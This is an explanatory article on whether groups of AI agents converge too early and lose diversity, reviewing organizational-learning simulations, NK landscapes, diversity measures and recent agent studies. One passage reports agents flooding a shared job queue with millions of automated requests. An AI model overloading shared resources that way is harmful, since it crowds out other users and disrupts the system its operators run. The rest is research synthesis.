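# Do coordinated groups of AI agents converge too early and lose diversity?

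## What it means for a group of agents to converge too early

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in steps, using tools, messages and memory. Companies and researchers now often put many agents on one task and let them read one another's results. Such a group can try more options than a single agent in the same time. It can also settle on one option when it could still find better ones, which is roughly what researchers mean by premature convergence. The risk is greater for AI agents than for people because the agents in a group are often copies of one model.

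Suppose a hundred agents are looking for a better way to train a small language model. Each writes its results to a shared log and reads the log before choosing its next experiment. In the first hour, one agent reports an idea that gains three points. For each of the other agents individually, it makes sense to build on that idea rather than try one with no known gain. By evening, nearly all hundred are tuning variants of it. The log fills with evidence about that idea, and other ideas look weak mostly because the agents haven't spent time on them.

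A smaller version occurred in practice when Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Athanor*, gave four copies of Claude Opus 5.5 a raw language model, 32 graphics processors and 104 hours to train it as well as they could. Within the first hour, all four had picked the same public collection of reasoning examples as their main training data. It made up 76 to 87 percent of the public data in each agent's first mixture, and the agents looked at only 43 of the 447 available datasets. Zhou and colleagues attribute this early match to the agents' common origin, since copies of one model start with the same expectations about what will work. A common log was probably not the cause, because the agents left no notes for one another until hour 15.8. A group can therefore become uniform with or without communication.

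A fleet is many agents, often copies of one model, working on a common task or in a common environment. Its shared memory is any record that outlasts a single agent's session and that the others can read. In *Athanor* this was a journal of every job, the ancestry of every trained model, full transcripts and the agents' notes. Topology is the pattern of who receives whose messages. A log that everyone reads connects every agent to every other, but a fleet might also work in closed subgroups, or in a chain where each agent sees only its predecessor's work. Agents can leave available connections unused. The four agents in *Athanor* could fetch one another's trained models, but none did until 56 seconds after the operator told them that the result would count for the team.

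### When agreement is premature

Members of a group sometimes need to make the same choice, even though it matters much less which choice they make. Drivers have to keep to one side of the road, for example, and programmers have to write files in one format. A convention is a way of acting that each member follows because the others do, when another way could have worked. Groups of AI agents run into problems without conventions. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes agents that shared a job queue of limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They flooded it with automated requests, and in one run the system accepted 117 jobs out of 2.4 million requests. Agents can also act alike and still lack the convention they need. When 30 agents began building a game at the same moment, 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name, but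 they needed a convention that would produce different names.

A group can also agree because it has tried the alternatives and found them worse. If all hundred agents in a fleet end up on one idea, they may have searched properly, so uniformity at the end is weak evidence about whether they converged too early.

To show that a group converged too early, one has to show that a better option existed than the one it took, that the group could have found it with the means it had, and that the improvement was worth the further search. *Athanor* illustrates how hard this is. A better model certainly existed, since the vendor's own reasoning version of the same small model scores 80.5 on the six-task suite, where the agents' best scores 67.3. But the vendor says it builds its small models by distillation, which means training them on the outputs of its larger ones, and the rules barred the agents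 from calling any larger model. The vendor's score therefore does not establish that the agents could have produced a model that good.

The agents did try alternatives. At hour 36, one agent noticed that all the team's models relied on one collection of data, so it trained a new line of models on different data. The new line stayed near 55 points while the team's best was near 62, and the agent dropped it. A second alternative also scored lower. These results give some support to the team's choice, but each alternative got only one round of experiments, while four agents had been refining the main line since the first day. No agent compared two data sources with everything else held equal, so it is unclear whether the team converged too early.

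In *Fork-and-Flush*, Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026) come closer to fully demonstrating premature convergence, though for agents working alone. They ran the same agent eight times on one programming-contest problem. The runs levelled off at scores between 68.3 and 100.0, and the gaps persisted after considerable further computing. All eight runs had the same model and starting point, so the high scores show that better solutions existed and that this agent could find them.

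Cai and colleagues tested whether wider search was a better use of a fixed budget than one long run. Their procedure periodically starts four parallel continuations, keeps the files, clears the chat history and carries on from whichever continuation scores best. Over 13 tasks it averaged 0.78 on a normalized scale, against 0.47 for the single long run and 0.54 for the best of four independent shorter runs. On a code-breaking task, however, the single long run did better, with a mean of 155.3 against 144.6. The agents in the low-scoring runs had no other agents to copy, so an agent can get stuck early on its own.

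### Exploration, exploitation and the search landscape

Exploration means trying options of unknown value, and exploitation means using and refining the best known option. The terms are standard in organization science, largely because of James March's 1991 model of learning in organizations. Both activities compete for the same limited time and resources. An agent that only refines may perfect a mediocre idea, and one that only starts new ideas never develops any of them.

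People often picture the problem as a search landscape, a metaphor that *Local Optima Networks* (Ochoa, Verel and colleagues, 2014) traces to the geneticist Sewall Wright. Each point on the landscape is a possible solution, similar solutions lie next to each other, and the height of a point is its value. A searcher who only steps uphill stops at a local peak, a solution better than all its immediate neighbours, even if there is a much higher peak elsewhere.

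The NK model, which Stuart Kauffman, Simon Levin and Edward Weinberger developed in the late 1980s, generates such landscapes with adjustable ruggedness. A solution consists of N choices, each with two settings. Each choice contributes some value, and the contribution depends on its own setting and on the settings of K other choices:

$$H(\sigma) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} X_i(\sigma_i, \text{the settings of } K \text{ other choices})$$

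Here σ is the full list of settings, and the model draws the values of each X at random. Take a training recipe with ten yes-or-no choices, which allows 1,024 recipes. If K is 0, each choice contributes the same value whatever the others are, so a searcher can settle them one by one, and the landscape has a single peak. If K is 9, changing any one choice redraws all ten contributions, so a recipe's value doesn't help predict the values of its neighbours. The probability that a recipe beats all N of its neighbours, making it a local peak, is then 1/(N+1). *From Royal Road to Epistatic Road for Variable Length Evolution Algorithm* (2007) lists the resulting expected number of peaks, 2^N/(N+1), among the model's basic properties. That makes about 93 peaks for ten choices and about 50,000 for twenty.

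Most peaks may be low. Chen and Tang (2025), in *On the Fitness Landscape in the NK Model*, cite a large evolution experiment in which only 74 of 514 local peaks were high. *Biological Evolution and Statistical Physics* describes how populations on rugged landscapes get stuck at low peaks and cannot reach higher ones.

How much early agreement harms a fleet depends on the shape of the landscape. On a smooth landscape, every agent reaches the same peak, and copying the leader only gets them there sooner. On a rugged landscape, a hundred agents that climb from different places reach many peaks and can keep the best one, but they lose this advantage if they all gather around the first good point and explore a single hill. When K is small but not zero and the highest peaks have many settings in common, crowding around a good solution is a reasonable way to find a better one.

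Chen and Tang prove that on very rugged landscapes, where K grows in proportion to N, there are exponentially many near-best solutions, and any two of them differ in about half their choices. A fleet that has found one of these solutions loses little by missing the rest, but a fleet on a merely decent peak cannot count on small improvements to reach a better one far away.

Real research also gives more reason for caution than the basic NK model does, because experiments return noisy scores, whereas a searcher in the model reads heights exactly. When the *Athanor* agents re-evaluated 23 of their best candidates, the first score was higher than the average of the later ones in 19 cases. The average difference across all 23 was only 0.4 points, but an idea that the whole group adopts because it had the best first score is likely to be somewhat worse than it looked.

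### How researchers measure diversity

To tell whether a group has narrowed, researchers need to measure how varied its ideas are. The usual method starts with an embedding, a list of several hundred or more numbers that a language model assigns to a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Each list is a vector, which can be pictured as an arrow in a space of many dimensions. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Cosine distance is 1 minus cosine similarity. The most common measure of variety is the mean pairwise distance, the average cosine distance over all pairs in a set.

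Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, proposed a measure that works more like a count. For n items, write the similarity of every pair into an n-by-n matrix K (unrelated to the K of the NK model), with 1s on the diagonal, and divide by n. The eigenvalues λ of the result are never negative and sum to 1, so one can treat them as shares of the set that fall to distinct directions of variation. The Vendi score is the exponential of their entropy:

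$$VS = \exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\right)$$

The result is an effective number of distinct items. The table gives this number for sets of ten items, with similarity 1 within a cluster and 0 between clusters.

| Ten items | Nonzero eigenvalues of K/10 | Vendi score | Mean pairwise distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All identical | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Nine identical, one unlike them | 0.9 and 0.1 | 1.38 | 0.20 |
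| Two clusters of five | 0.5 and 0.5 | 2 | 0.56 |
| Five pairs | five of 0.2 | 5 | 0.89 |
| All wholly dissimilar | ten of 0.1 | 10 | 1 |

Going from five kinds of item to ten doubles the Vendi score but barely changes the mean distance. An effective number also makes it easy to see that more agents don't necessarily produce more ideas. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) used a related count based on the words in each proposal, and found 39.3 effective clusters of ideas from a single generalist agent, 41.1 from ten parallel agents with identical prompts, and 74.1 from a team with specialist roles.

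No measure of diversity is reliable in every respect. In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 measures on sets of sentences that differed only in how many topics they covered, how evenly they covered them, or how far apart the topics were. The Vendi score ordered the sets fairly well, with an average rank correlation of 0.77, and mean pairwise distance did worse. Some results changed with the embedding model. Both measures did better against human judgments. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) asked five experts which of two sets of research proposals was more diverse. The Vendi score matched the experts' judgments in 87 percent of cases, and mean pairwise distance matched them in 81 percent.

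### Which diversity, and what it is for

Within-run diversity is how widely one group ranges during its work, and cross-run diversity is how much separate groups differ. Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, compute within-run diversity as the cosine distance between a conversation's current ten rounds and its first ten, and cross-run diversity as the average distance between separate conversations at the same stage. Their within-run figure would also be high for a group that jumped to a new subject and stayed there, so they read it together with a Vendi score for each stretch of ten rounds.

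Search runs can each have little diversity and still differ from one another. The eight runs in *Fork-and-Flush* each stayed in a small region of the possible solutions, yet together they occupied five regions. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) argues that when agents debate a fixed prompt, a fall in diversity within sessions necessarily brings a fall between them. Runs can also contain varied proposals but end with the same result. In an example from *The Interaction Tax* (2026), three models proposed different solutions to a mathematical problem, but merging their proposals produced the same trivial solution in every run.

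Correlated error is the tendency of two models to be wrong on the same cases, or to give the same wrong answer. It is the main worry about monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on one model or on models that make similar errors. Varied ideas don't prevent it. The four *Athanor* agents contributed different technical improvements, but all four rarely checked whether the answers in their training data were correct. One planned a filter for bad answers and never ran it.

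Diversity helps a search only if it leads to something better, and outputs can have distant embeddings without differing in a useful way. Kong and colleagues raised one model's temperature, a setting that makes its word choice more random, from 0 to 2. Its vocabulary grew about 36-fold, but its within-run diversity fell from 0.15 to 0.02. When they trained a model to produce varied output, the distance between runs rose, but largely because each run degenerated into its own repetitive nonsense. Friedman and Dieng advise using the Vendi score, which measures diversity, alongside a measure of quality, and *Quality-Weighted Vendi Scores And Their Application To Diverse Experimental Design* (2024) includes each item's quality in the score itself.

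A search does not always need more breadth. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had teams of five agents with a shared forum and leaderboard look for training methods that reduce faults such as deception in small models. The variety of methods the agents proposed stayed flat or declined slightly while their scores kept rising, and across ten such problems breadth of exploration did not correlate with performance. This is evidence against treating variety as a goal in itself, but weaker evidence that the teams had searched enough, since nobody ran the same teams with a much broader search.

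## Simulations of groups that learn from one another

In a simulation, a researcher can run the same group hundreds of times, changing only how quickly its members copy one another or whom they can see, and compare the results with a best solution fixed in advance. This is hard to do with working agents. The simulated members follow simple rules instead of using language models, and most of this work predates language-model agents, but it is still the main source of the expectation that a tightly connected group will settle on a solution too early.

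### March's model of a shared code

*Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991) models how a firm and its employees learn from each other. The firm stores what it knows in procedures, norms and rules, which March calls the organizational code. This is one kind of shared code, which is the set of common beliefs, labels or procedures that members of a group use to understand and coordinate with one another. Employees learn the code, and the code changes as the firm adopts the beliefs of its better-informed employees. In a fleet of AI agents, a common page of recommended practice would play the same part.

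Reality in the model is a list of 30 dimensions, each of which is 1 or −1 with equal probability. Each of 50 members holds a belief about every dimension, either 1, −1 or 0, where 0 means no opinion. These beliefs are random at first, so a typical member starts right on a third of the dimensions and wrong on another third. The code has one entry per dimension, each starting at 0.

In each period, members learn from the code. Wherever the code has an entry other than 0 and a member disagrees with it, the member adopts that entry with probability p1, the socialization rate. The code, in turn, learns from the members who are right on more dimensions than it is. If the majority of these superior members disagree with the code on some dimension, the code keeps its old entry with probability

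$$P(\text{unchanged}) = (1 - p_2)^k$$

Here p2 is the code's learning rate, and k is the number of superior members who disagree with the code on that dimension minus the number who agree. With p2 = 0.5 and k = 3, the probability that the code stays the same is 0.5³ = 0.125, so it changes seven times out of eight. With k = 1 it changes half the time, and with k = 10 it almost always changes.

Nobody in the model observes reality or runs an experiment, and members don't copy one another directly. Eventually the code and all 50 members hold the same belief on every dimension, whether or not it is true, and their beliefs stop changing.

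Even so, the group ends up knowing much more than any member did at the start. The best of 50 random members typically begins with about 16 of the 30 dimensions right. In *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, Rodan (2005) reran the model with March's original program. The groups reached 0.70 to 0.82 on a scale where guessing scores 0 and full knowledge scores 1, so they had roughly 85 to 91 percent of the dimensions right. They improved by pooling their beliefs. Members whose beliefs are more accurate than a fairly good code are right more often than wrong, and if their errors are independent, the majority view of several such members is more reliable than the view of any one of them.

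March found that groups ended up knowing more when members were socialized slowly rather than quickly, and that slow-learning members with a fast-learning code were by far the best combination. The code can learn only from members who disagree with it. When p1 is 0.1, a member's disagreement lasts ten periods on average, which gives the code time to adopt the member's belief if it is right. When p1 is 0.9, the disagreement lasts barely more than one period. Fast learners gain at first because the code is usually closer to the truth than they are, but they remove the variety the code could have learned from.

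### Who pays for the variety

March also mixed fast learners (p1 = 0.9) with slow ones (p1 = 0.1). For any given average rate, the mixed group ended with more knowledge than a group whose members all learned at that average. Before the group reached agreement, the slow learners contributed most of the improvement to the code, but they knew less than the fast learners, who got most of the gain. Slow learners help fast learners without being helped in return. Members therefore have no personal reason to be slow, so a group whose members choose their own rates will probably have too few slow learners.

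The operator of a fleet of agents can preserve diversity more easily than the manager of a firm can, because the operator can instruct some agents to ignore the shared log for a day. But an agent that tries to maximize its own score has the same reason to read the log as the members in March's model have to learn the organization's code.

Turnover is another source of variety. Suppose each member leaves with probability p3 per period and a newcomer with random beliefs replaces them. When socialization is slow, turnover only lowers the code's knowledge, because people leave before the group has used what they know. When socialization is fast, moderate turnover raises the code's knowledge. Newcomers know less on average than the people they replace, but the code already contains what those people know, and a newcomer is sometimes right where the code is wrong.

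Turnover matters most when reality changes. In March's test, each of the 30 dimensions flipped with probability p4 = 0.02 per period, or about one flip every two periods overall. Without turnover, the group learned for a while, agreed, and then stopped adapting, and its knowledge fell to the level of chance. At this rate of change, beliefs that no longer change lose 4 percent of their remaining advantage over guessing each period, which halves the advantage in about 17 periods. With turnover of 0.1, or about five members per period, the code's knowledge stayed moderate throughout.

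These newcomers' beliefs are independent of the code, and March warns that recruits whose beliefs resembled it would be much less useful. This is a problem for AI fleets, because replacing an agent with a fresh copy of the same model removes whatever the old agent had absorbed from the log, but the new agent starts with the same expectations as all the others did.

Rodan's extensions weaken the case for slow learning, because fast copying was harmful only when nothing replaced the variety it removed. In a stable world with turnover above about 3 percent per period, groups with faster socialization knew more, the reverse of March's result. In a changing world, the threshold was about 10 percent.

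Rodan also let members experiment by changing a belief at random. In a stable world, moderate experimentation helped a great deal as long as members could experiment on any question, including ones the code had settled. A rule that allowed experiments only where the code had no entry had almost no effect. In a stable world with fast socialization, the code filled up so quickly that the rule allowed only about one in 150 attempted experiments. This is an argument against telling a fleet of agents to explore only questions that their shared notes don't cover.

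### When only the best result counts

In March's second model, one organization competes to finish first against N rivals whose results come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. If its own results come from the same distribution, its chance of winning is 1/(N+1). Against a single rival, only its mean matters, and a higher mean always helps. As the number of rivals grows, its variance matters more, and in the limit its mean becomes irrelevant because only an extraordinary result will win.

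March infers from this that several independent projects may do better than a single coordinated one, though he does not simulate the comparison. Coordination raises the average and makes results more reliable, but it removes some of the extreme successes. The same reasoning applies to a fleet whose operator keeps only its best result. Suppose ten independent projects would score 50 on average, with a standard deviation of 10. The best of the ten will average about 65, so a single coordinated project is the better choice only if its expected score is above 65.

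However, the ten projects need to be independent. If their results had a correlation of 0.75, perhaps because copies of one model ran all ten, the best result would average only about 58. The advantage also disappears when the worst result matters more than the best. For example, an operator who needs a service to keep running should prefer coordination for its reliability.

### Who can see whom

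In March's model of a firm, everyone learns from one central code. Later models let members copy one another, so who is connected to whom matters as well as how fast they learn. Lazer and Friedman (2007) placed simulated searchers at random points on an NK landscape. Each searcher looked at its neighbours' solutions and copied the best one if it scored higher than the searcher's own. Otherwise, the searcher changed one digit of its own solution and kept the change if the score rose.

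Lazer and Friedman compared an efficient network, in which every searcher sees all the others, with an inefficient one, in which each sees only its neighbors, so information takes many steps to cross the group. On rugged landscapes, the inefficient network found better solutions in the long run. Frequent copying also raised scores early but lowered them later. On simple landscapes, the efficient network did better because it spread the answer sooner.

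The scoring makes these differences look large. Lazer and Friedman divided each score by the landscape's maximum and raised the result to the eighth power, so that most solutions would be mediocre and only a few very good. A solution at 90 percent of the maximum therefore scores 0.43. This scaling doesn't change the ranking of the networks at a given peak height, but a gap between two curves in these studies can reflect a much smaller gap in the underlying values.

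In *Exploration and Exploitation in Complex Networks* (2006), a working paper published in 2010 as *Balancing Exploration and Exploitation Through Structural Design*, Fang, Lee and Schilling looked for the best degree of separation. They kept March's reality of 1s and −1s, now with 100 dimensions, but dropped the central code. On each dimension, a member adopted the majority belief of its higher-scoring contacts with probability 0.3. Beliefs were scored in bundles of five, and a member earned 5 points for getting all five right but nothing for getting four right.

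The members worked in subgroups of seven. Fang and colleagues replaced a fraction β of the links with random links across the organization and averaged 100 runs for each value of β. The long-run score was highest when β was around 0.1, with about a tenth of the links leading out of the subgroup, and fell as β rose towards 1. The score was about 36.7 out of 100 when every member saw every other member, and close to zero when the subgroups were completely isolated.

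The last figure needs some care because an isolated subgroup has almost nothing to copy. A random member has a given bundle entirely right with probability (1/3)⁵, or 1 in 243, so seven members with 20 bundles each start with, on average, fewer than one correct bundle between them. With the 280 members that the text describes (the paper's parameter list has 1,000), for about two thirds of the bundles, at least one member has the correct version from the outset. The organization has to combine these correct bundles before copying eliminates some of them.

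But members in this model never try anything themselves, and AI agents that can run experiments would not be stuck at zero if an operator separated them. The finding that transfers best to such agents is that connecting everyone hurts the group, since it also appears in Lazer and Friedman's model, where members do search on their own.

### The copying rule matters as much as the network

The main objection to these findings came from an experiment with people, in which Mason and Watts (2012) found that efficient networks did better even on a landscape with several peaks. Barkoczi and Galesic (2016), in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, suspected that the people in that experiment had followed a different rule for copying than the simulated searchers did.

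The simulations used 100 searchers in ten networks, with 15-digit solutions, 200 time steps and 1,000 repetitions. In one version, each searcher looked at three others and considered the best performer's solution. In the other, it considered the most common solution among the three, or searched on its own if all three differed. Under both rules, it switched only if the new solution scored higher than its own, and otherwise it tried changing one digit.

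Inefficient networks scored higher when members copied the best performer, as in Lazer and Friedman, but efficient networks scored higher when members copied the majority. A network's diameter (the longest of the shortest paths between its members) had a correlation with its average score of 0.83 under the first rule and −0.77 under the second. The exact values are not very reliable, because there were only ten networks and some had equal diameters, but the change of sign is clear.

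The majority rule delays copying. There are 32,768 possible solutions, so three randomly placed searchers will almost never share one at the start, and each has to improve its own solution alone. Copying begins only once several searchers have reached the same solution, and by then the group has already explored a good deal. A dense network then helps by spreading good solutions. When searchers copy the best performer instead, the whole group can quickly converge on the first high-scoring solution, so slow communication helps guard against this.

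Majority copying with samples of three also reached higher scores than best-performer copying in every network. On the rugged landscape, samples of nine did worse than samples of three under both rules. On the landscape with a single peak, copying the best performer got everyone to the peak fastest.

A leaderboard that every agent can read combines best-performer copying with a fully connected network, which, judging by these results, works poorly on a rugged problem. An operator could restrict who sees the leaderboard, or could show how many agents reached each solution independently. The second remedy depends on the agents actually being independent. If three copies of one model propose the same idea in the first hour, they may agree only because they are copies, and the delay that made majority copying work will be gone.

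The best choice of network also depends on how much the members differ. *Network structure shapes the impact of diversity in collective learning* (Baumann, Czaplicka and Rahwan, 2024) simulated groups of learners with different skills. Diverse skills always hurt performance on simple tasks. On complex tasks, they helped in dense networks but hurt in sparse ones. The benefits of separate teams and specialist roles may therefore not add up when a system uses both.

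### Diversity that lasts long enough

Philosophers of science reached similar conclusions with a different model, in which the problem is hard because results are noisy. Zollman (2007) used a model from economics in which scientists choose between methods of unknown value and learn from their own and their colleagues' results. A community could be more reliable when its members knew less about one another's results, but it took longer to reach the right answer.

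Suppose an established method works half the time and a new one works 55 percent of the time. In its first ten trials, the new method has about a 26 percent chance of succeeding fewer than five times. If every scientist sees those ten trials and no others, all of them may drop the new method, and no further results will correct the mistake. If only a few see them, the others keep testing it. Similarly, when a fleet of agents shares a log, one unlucky run can lead every agent to drop a good idea.

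Zollman later called the goal transient diversity, meaning that a group should keep its options open long enough not to discard a good one, and then agree. He considered two ways of maintaining diversity among scientists, limiting their information and giving them extreme initial beliefs. Using both at once makes "the diversity too stable" (quoted on Concept Cartography's *transient diversity* page) and gives worse results than using either alone.

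Smaldino, Moser and colleagues (2024), in *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving*, argue that most of the known remedies work by temporarily preserving diversity. These remedies include sparse networks, slow learning, copying errors, stubbornness, varied starting points and mild distrust of outsiders. Each widens the search or delays agreement, but the group takes longer to reach a solution. On this reading, Barkoczi and Galesic's result fits the same principle, because majority copying also preserves diversity and so makes a sparse network unnecessary.

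The principle depends on conditions assumed in the models that Smaldino and colleagues review: the problem is well specified and too hard for one member to solve alone, and members agree on which solutions are better and want the same outcome. Delaying convergence doesn't help with easy problems, and when members' interests conflict, diversity can end in stalemate. Wu and O'Connor (2023) add in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* that the mechanisms that preserve diversity can do harm when a community is slow to accept a theory that works.

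The principle also gives no way to tell in advance how long diversity should last. Fang and colleagues' nearly isolated subgroups kept their differences longest but scored badly, because good ideas did not spread between them. We can say that their diversity lasted too long, but only after seeing the score. The case for any particular network, including a sparse one, is weaker than the case for transient diversity. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017), a reply to Zollman, argues that the benefit of reduced communication depends on the model's parameters, and a real community rarely knows which parameters describe it.

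There is some early evidence on whether the principle carries over to language models. *When Outputs Disperse, Does Epistemic Revision Follow?* (2026) compared permanent disagreement with temporary dissent in groups of models. The results for GPT-4o mini fitted the principle. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, temporary dissent helped only when the models revised their views as well as their wording. This distinction doesn't arise for a simulated searcher, which has no views separate from its solution.

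### Researchers who consult the same AI

*Epistemic Monocultures and the Effect of AI Personalization* (O'Brien, Fazelpour and colleagues, 2025) adapts Lazer and Friedman's model to a community of scientists with access to an AI system. One hundred simulated researchers search an NK landscape with N = 20 and K = 5. In each round, a researcher has a 25 percent chance of learning from others, and otherwise tries changing one digit of its own solution.

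The AI advises on only the last four digits. In the main study, users consult it instead of copying a neighbour. The shared version picks one of the ten best researchers at random and passes on that researcher's last four digits. The personalized version tests all 16 settings of those digits against the rest of the user's solution and returns the best. Users adopt the advice only if it improves their score. O'Brien and colleagues compared communities with each version, a community without AI, and a mixed one in which half the researchers had the personalized version.

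The shared AI helped early, but the community then settled on an inferior solution. O'Brien and colleagues measured variety with the Hamming distance, the share of digits on which two researchers differ. Variety fell faster with the shared AI than with no AI. The personalized AI preserved about as much variety as no AI if researchers consulted it sparingly.

In a second study, consulting the AI replaced a researcher's own search. The table shows which community did best in the long run and how each arrangement divides a researcher's turns, as calculated from the stated probabilities.

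| What the AI replaces | Chance of asking it | Own search | Copying a neighbour | Asking the AI | Best community |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 0.25 | 75% | 19% | 6% | Personalized |
| Copying | 0.75 | 75% | 6% | 19% | Mixed |
| Own search | 0.25 | 56% | 25% | 19% | Personalized, narrowly |
| Own search | 0.75 | 19% | 25% | 56% | Mixed |

Researchers who used the personalized AI heavily in place of their own search did worse in the long run than those with no AI. Its advice was valuable early on. Later, a researcher's last four digits were usually already as good as they could be, so the advice changed nothing but still used up a turn. The mixed community got the early gains while half of its members kept exploring.

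Losing diversity is therefore only part of the problem. In the second study, much of the harm comes from wasted turns, which a researcher could avoid by no longer asking the AI once its answers stop helping. O'Brien and colleagues' simulated researchers can't do that because they ask at a fixed rate. The result also depends on the landscape. When K was raised to 10, frequent use of the personalized AI helped, probably because each change elsewhere in a solution made new advice on the last four digits useful.

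Personalization in this model is also unusually good, because the AI has the exact value of every setting it tests and fits its advice to the user's whole solution. A commercial assistant that adapts its tone or examples to the user but recommends the same method to everyone would be closer to the shared version.

### What the simulations leave out

The members of these groups have no shared training. March's members begin with independent random beliefs, and Lazer and Friedman's searchers begin at independent random points. The remedies above all protect variety that is present at the start or that members generate by chance. If 50 members began with the same wrong belief on some dimension, the superior members would hold it too, and it would enter the code as their majority belief. Slower learning wouldn't help, because no member would hold a different belief.

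Copies of one language model fall somewhere between these extremes. The four *Athanor* agents all chose the same main data source, so a sparse network could not have preserved any variety on that question, though they differed on others. Applying the simulations to a fleet would require knowing how much its members differ before they communicate, but in the simulations that amount is assumed.

Most of the models also don't require searchers to make choices that fit together. A searcher's score depends only on its own solution and the landscape. March's model of competition is an exception, since an organization's rank also depends on its rivals' results, but even there no organization has to match its work to another's. Two agents writing parts of one program do have to make their work compatible, and one that explores alone, for example by trying a new file format, can lower the whole group's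 score.

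## Simulations of partners who must search and coordinate at once

When an agent's score depends on what another agent did, neither agent can tell from a bad score what to change. Suppose two engineers are designing windmill blades, and one chooses the material while the other chooses the shape. Light, curved blades catch the wind well but tend to be weak, so a material that suits one shape may fail in another. The engineers see only how the whole blade performs, so if a prototype does badly, they can't tell whether the material is at fault, the shape is at fault, or both are good choices that don't go together. If both engineers change something before the next test, the next result will be just as hard to interpret.

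In *Specialize or Coordinate?* (2011), a working paper developed into a journal article in 2014, Knudsen and Srikanth simulate two partners who must search and coordinate at once. They find that partners search too narrowly when they communicate often, but do worse still when they never communicate.

### Two specialists on one grid

The landscape is a grid of 64 materials by 64 shapes, or 4,096 possible blades. In the most instructive version, one blade is worth 1.00, another is worth 0.50, and nearly all the others are useless.

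Neither engineer can see the whole grid in detail. Each has a mental map that divides it into blocks, and the payoff they expect from a block is the average of the real payoffs inside it. At the start, the whole grid is a single block. The maps become finer as the engineers repeat four steps:

1. **Switch.** Each engineer moves to the block that looks best on their own map.
2. **Sample.** The materials engineer picks a row at random within their chosen block, and the shape engineer picks a column in the same way. Both receive the payoff of the cell where the row and column cross.
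3. **Dig.** If the payoff differs from what an engineer expected, the engineer may look more closely at the block and split it in two at a random point. "Wood", for example, becomes "pine" and "oak". Specialists nearly always split blocks along their own dimension.
4. **Recalculate.** The engineer works out the average payoff of each new block and starts again.

Each run ends when the pair finds the best blade or after 500 rounds. Knudsen and Srikanth average 300 runs for each condition. When the partners communicate, one engineer asks the other for one dividing line missing from the asker's map. The answer is always correct, but the engineer who asks gives up a turn of searching.

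### Mutual confusion and joint myopia

If the grid has only one peak, the partners always find it without communicating. Each engineer gradually works out which row or column contains the peak, and their two choices together select it.

Adding the second, lower peak cuts the average payoff of silent partners to 0.70. Say the better blade is at row 10, column 12, and the lesser one at row 50, column 40. If the materials engineer aims for the first and the shape engineer for the second, they land on row 10, column 40, which is worthless. Each is searching in a place that looks good on their own map, and neither can tell from the bad result that the other is aiming elsewhere. As their maps improve, the engineers come to expect the low payoff, so it no longer surprises them and they stop searching. Knudsen and Srikanth call this mutual confusion, in which partners with different pictures of the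 problem make choices that don't fit together and can't tell why from their shared results.

Even rare communication usually ends the confusion. In the 2014 article, partners who communicated about once in 20 rounds averaged 0.97. The average fell to 0.93 when they communicated once in ten rounds, and to 0.91 when they communicated every other round. The loss comes from joint myopia. Partners align their maps so early that both know the same small region in detail and see no reason to look elsewhere. Partners who communicated every other round almost stopped digging within 50 rounds, while those who communicated rarely were still digging after 250.

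If every pair had ended on one of the two peaks, an average of 0.91 would mean that 18 percent were on the lower one, compared with 6 percent at an average of 0.97. On this grid, a little communication works best. Compared with the best rate, communicating too often lowers the average by 0.06, and not communicating lowers it by 0.27.

Greater individual skill did not make up for a lack of communication. In the 2014 article, partners who understood both materials and shapes but didn't communicate averaged only 0.60. The working paper reports a similar figure, 0.63, and explains why. Each partner quickly finds promising combinations in both dimensions, which gives the pair more ways to mismatch their choices. These pairs often came close to the better peak without reaching it, and 37 percent of them failed to coordinate.

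Partners who started with the same map did better, averaging 0.85. *How Initial Representations Shape Coupled Learning Processes* (Puranam and Swamy, 2016) found that shared beliefs can help even when they are wrong. When communication was limited and individuals learned fast, learners who began with incorrect beliefs could do better than learners with no prior preference, or than a mixed group in which only some had correct beliefs. In this setting a shared false belief at least makes a partner predictable, whereas in March's model it would only have done harm.

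Random experiments also have a different effect when partners depend on each other. They helped Rodan's groups, whose members were scored on their own beliefs. But in the windmill model, even a little randomness in where the partners looked was very harmful, because when one partner looked somewhere at random, the other became confused about the consequences of their own choices.

### How much communication is best depends on the landscape

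The working paper covers four kinds of grid. Its figures for two peaks differ slightly from those in the later article.

| How the two specialists work | One peak | Two unequal peaks | Ridge of equal peaks | Ridge with one higher peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No communication | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Once in 20 rounds | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Once in 10 rounds | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.58 | 0.85 |
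| Once in 2 rounds | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Each designs a whole blade, and both adopt the better one | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

The ridge has many equally good blades along a diagonal, each pairing a different material with a different shape, so the partners only need to aim for the same one. Partners who don't communicate almost never manage this, and more communication helps throughout the range that Knudsen and Srikanth tested. As with choosing a file format, early agreement does no harm.

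When one point on the ridge is higher than the rest, partners who share their maps get the best final result if they communicate rarely. But they get a higher total over the 500 rounds if they communicate frequently, 396 against 331, because they start earning sooner. An operator who uses the group's output along the way might therefore prefer frequent communication, even though the final design is slightly worse.

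The ridge is hard only because of how the engineers divide the work. If it ran parallel to one side of the grid, each engineer could choose well without communicating. Changing who decides what can therefore reduce the need for coordination.

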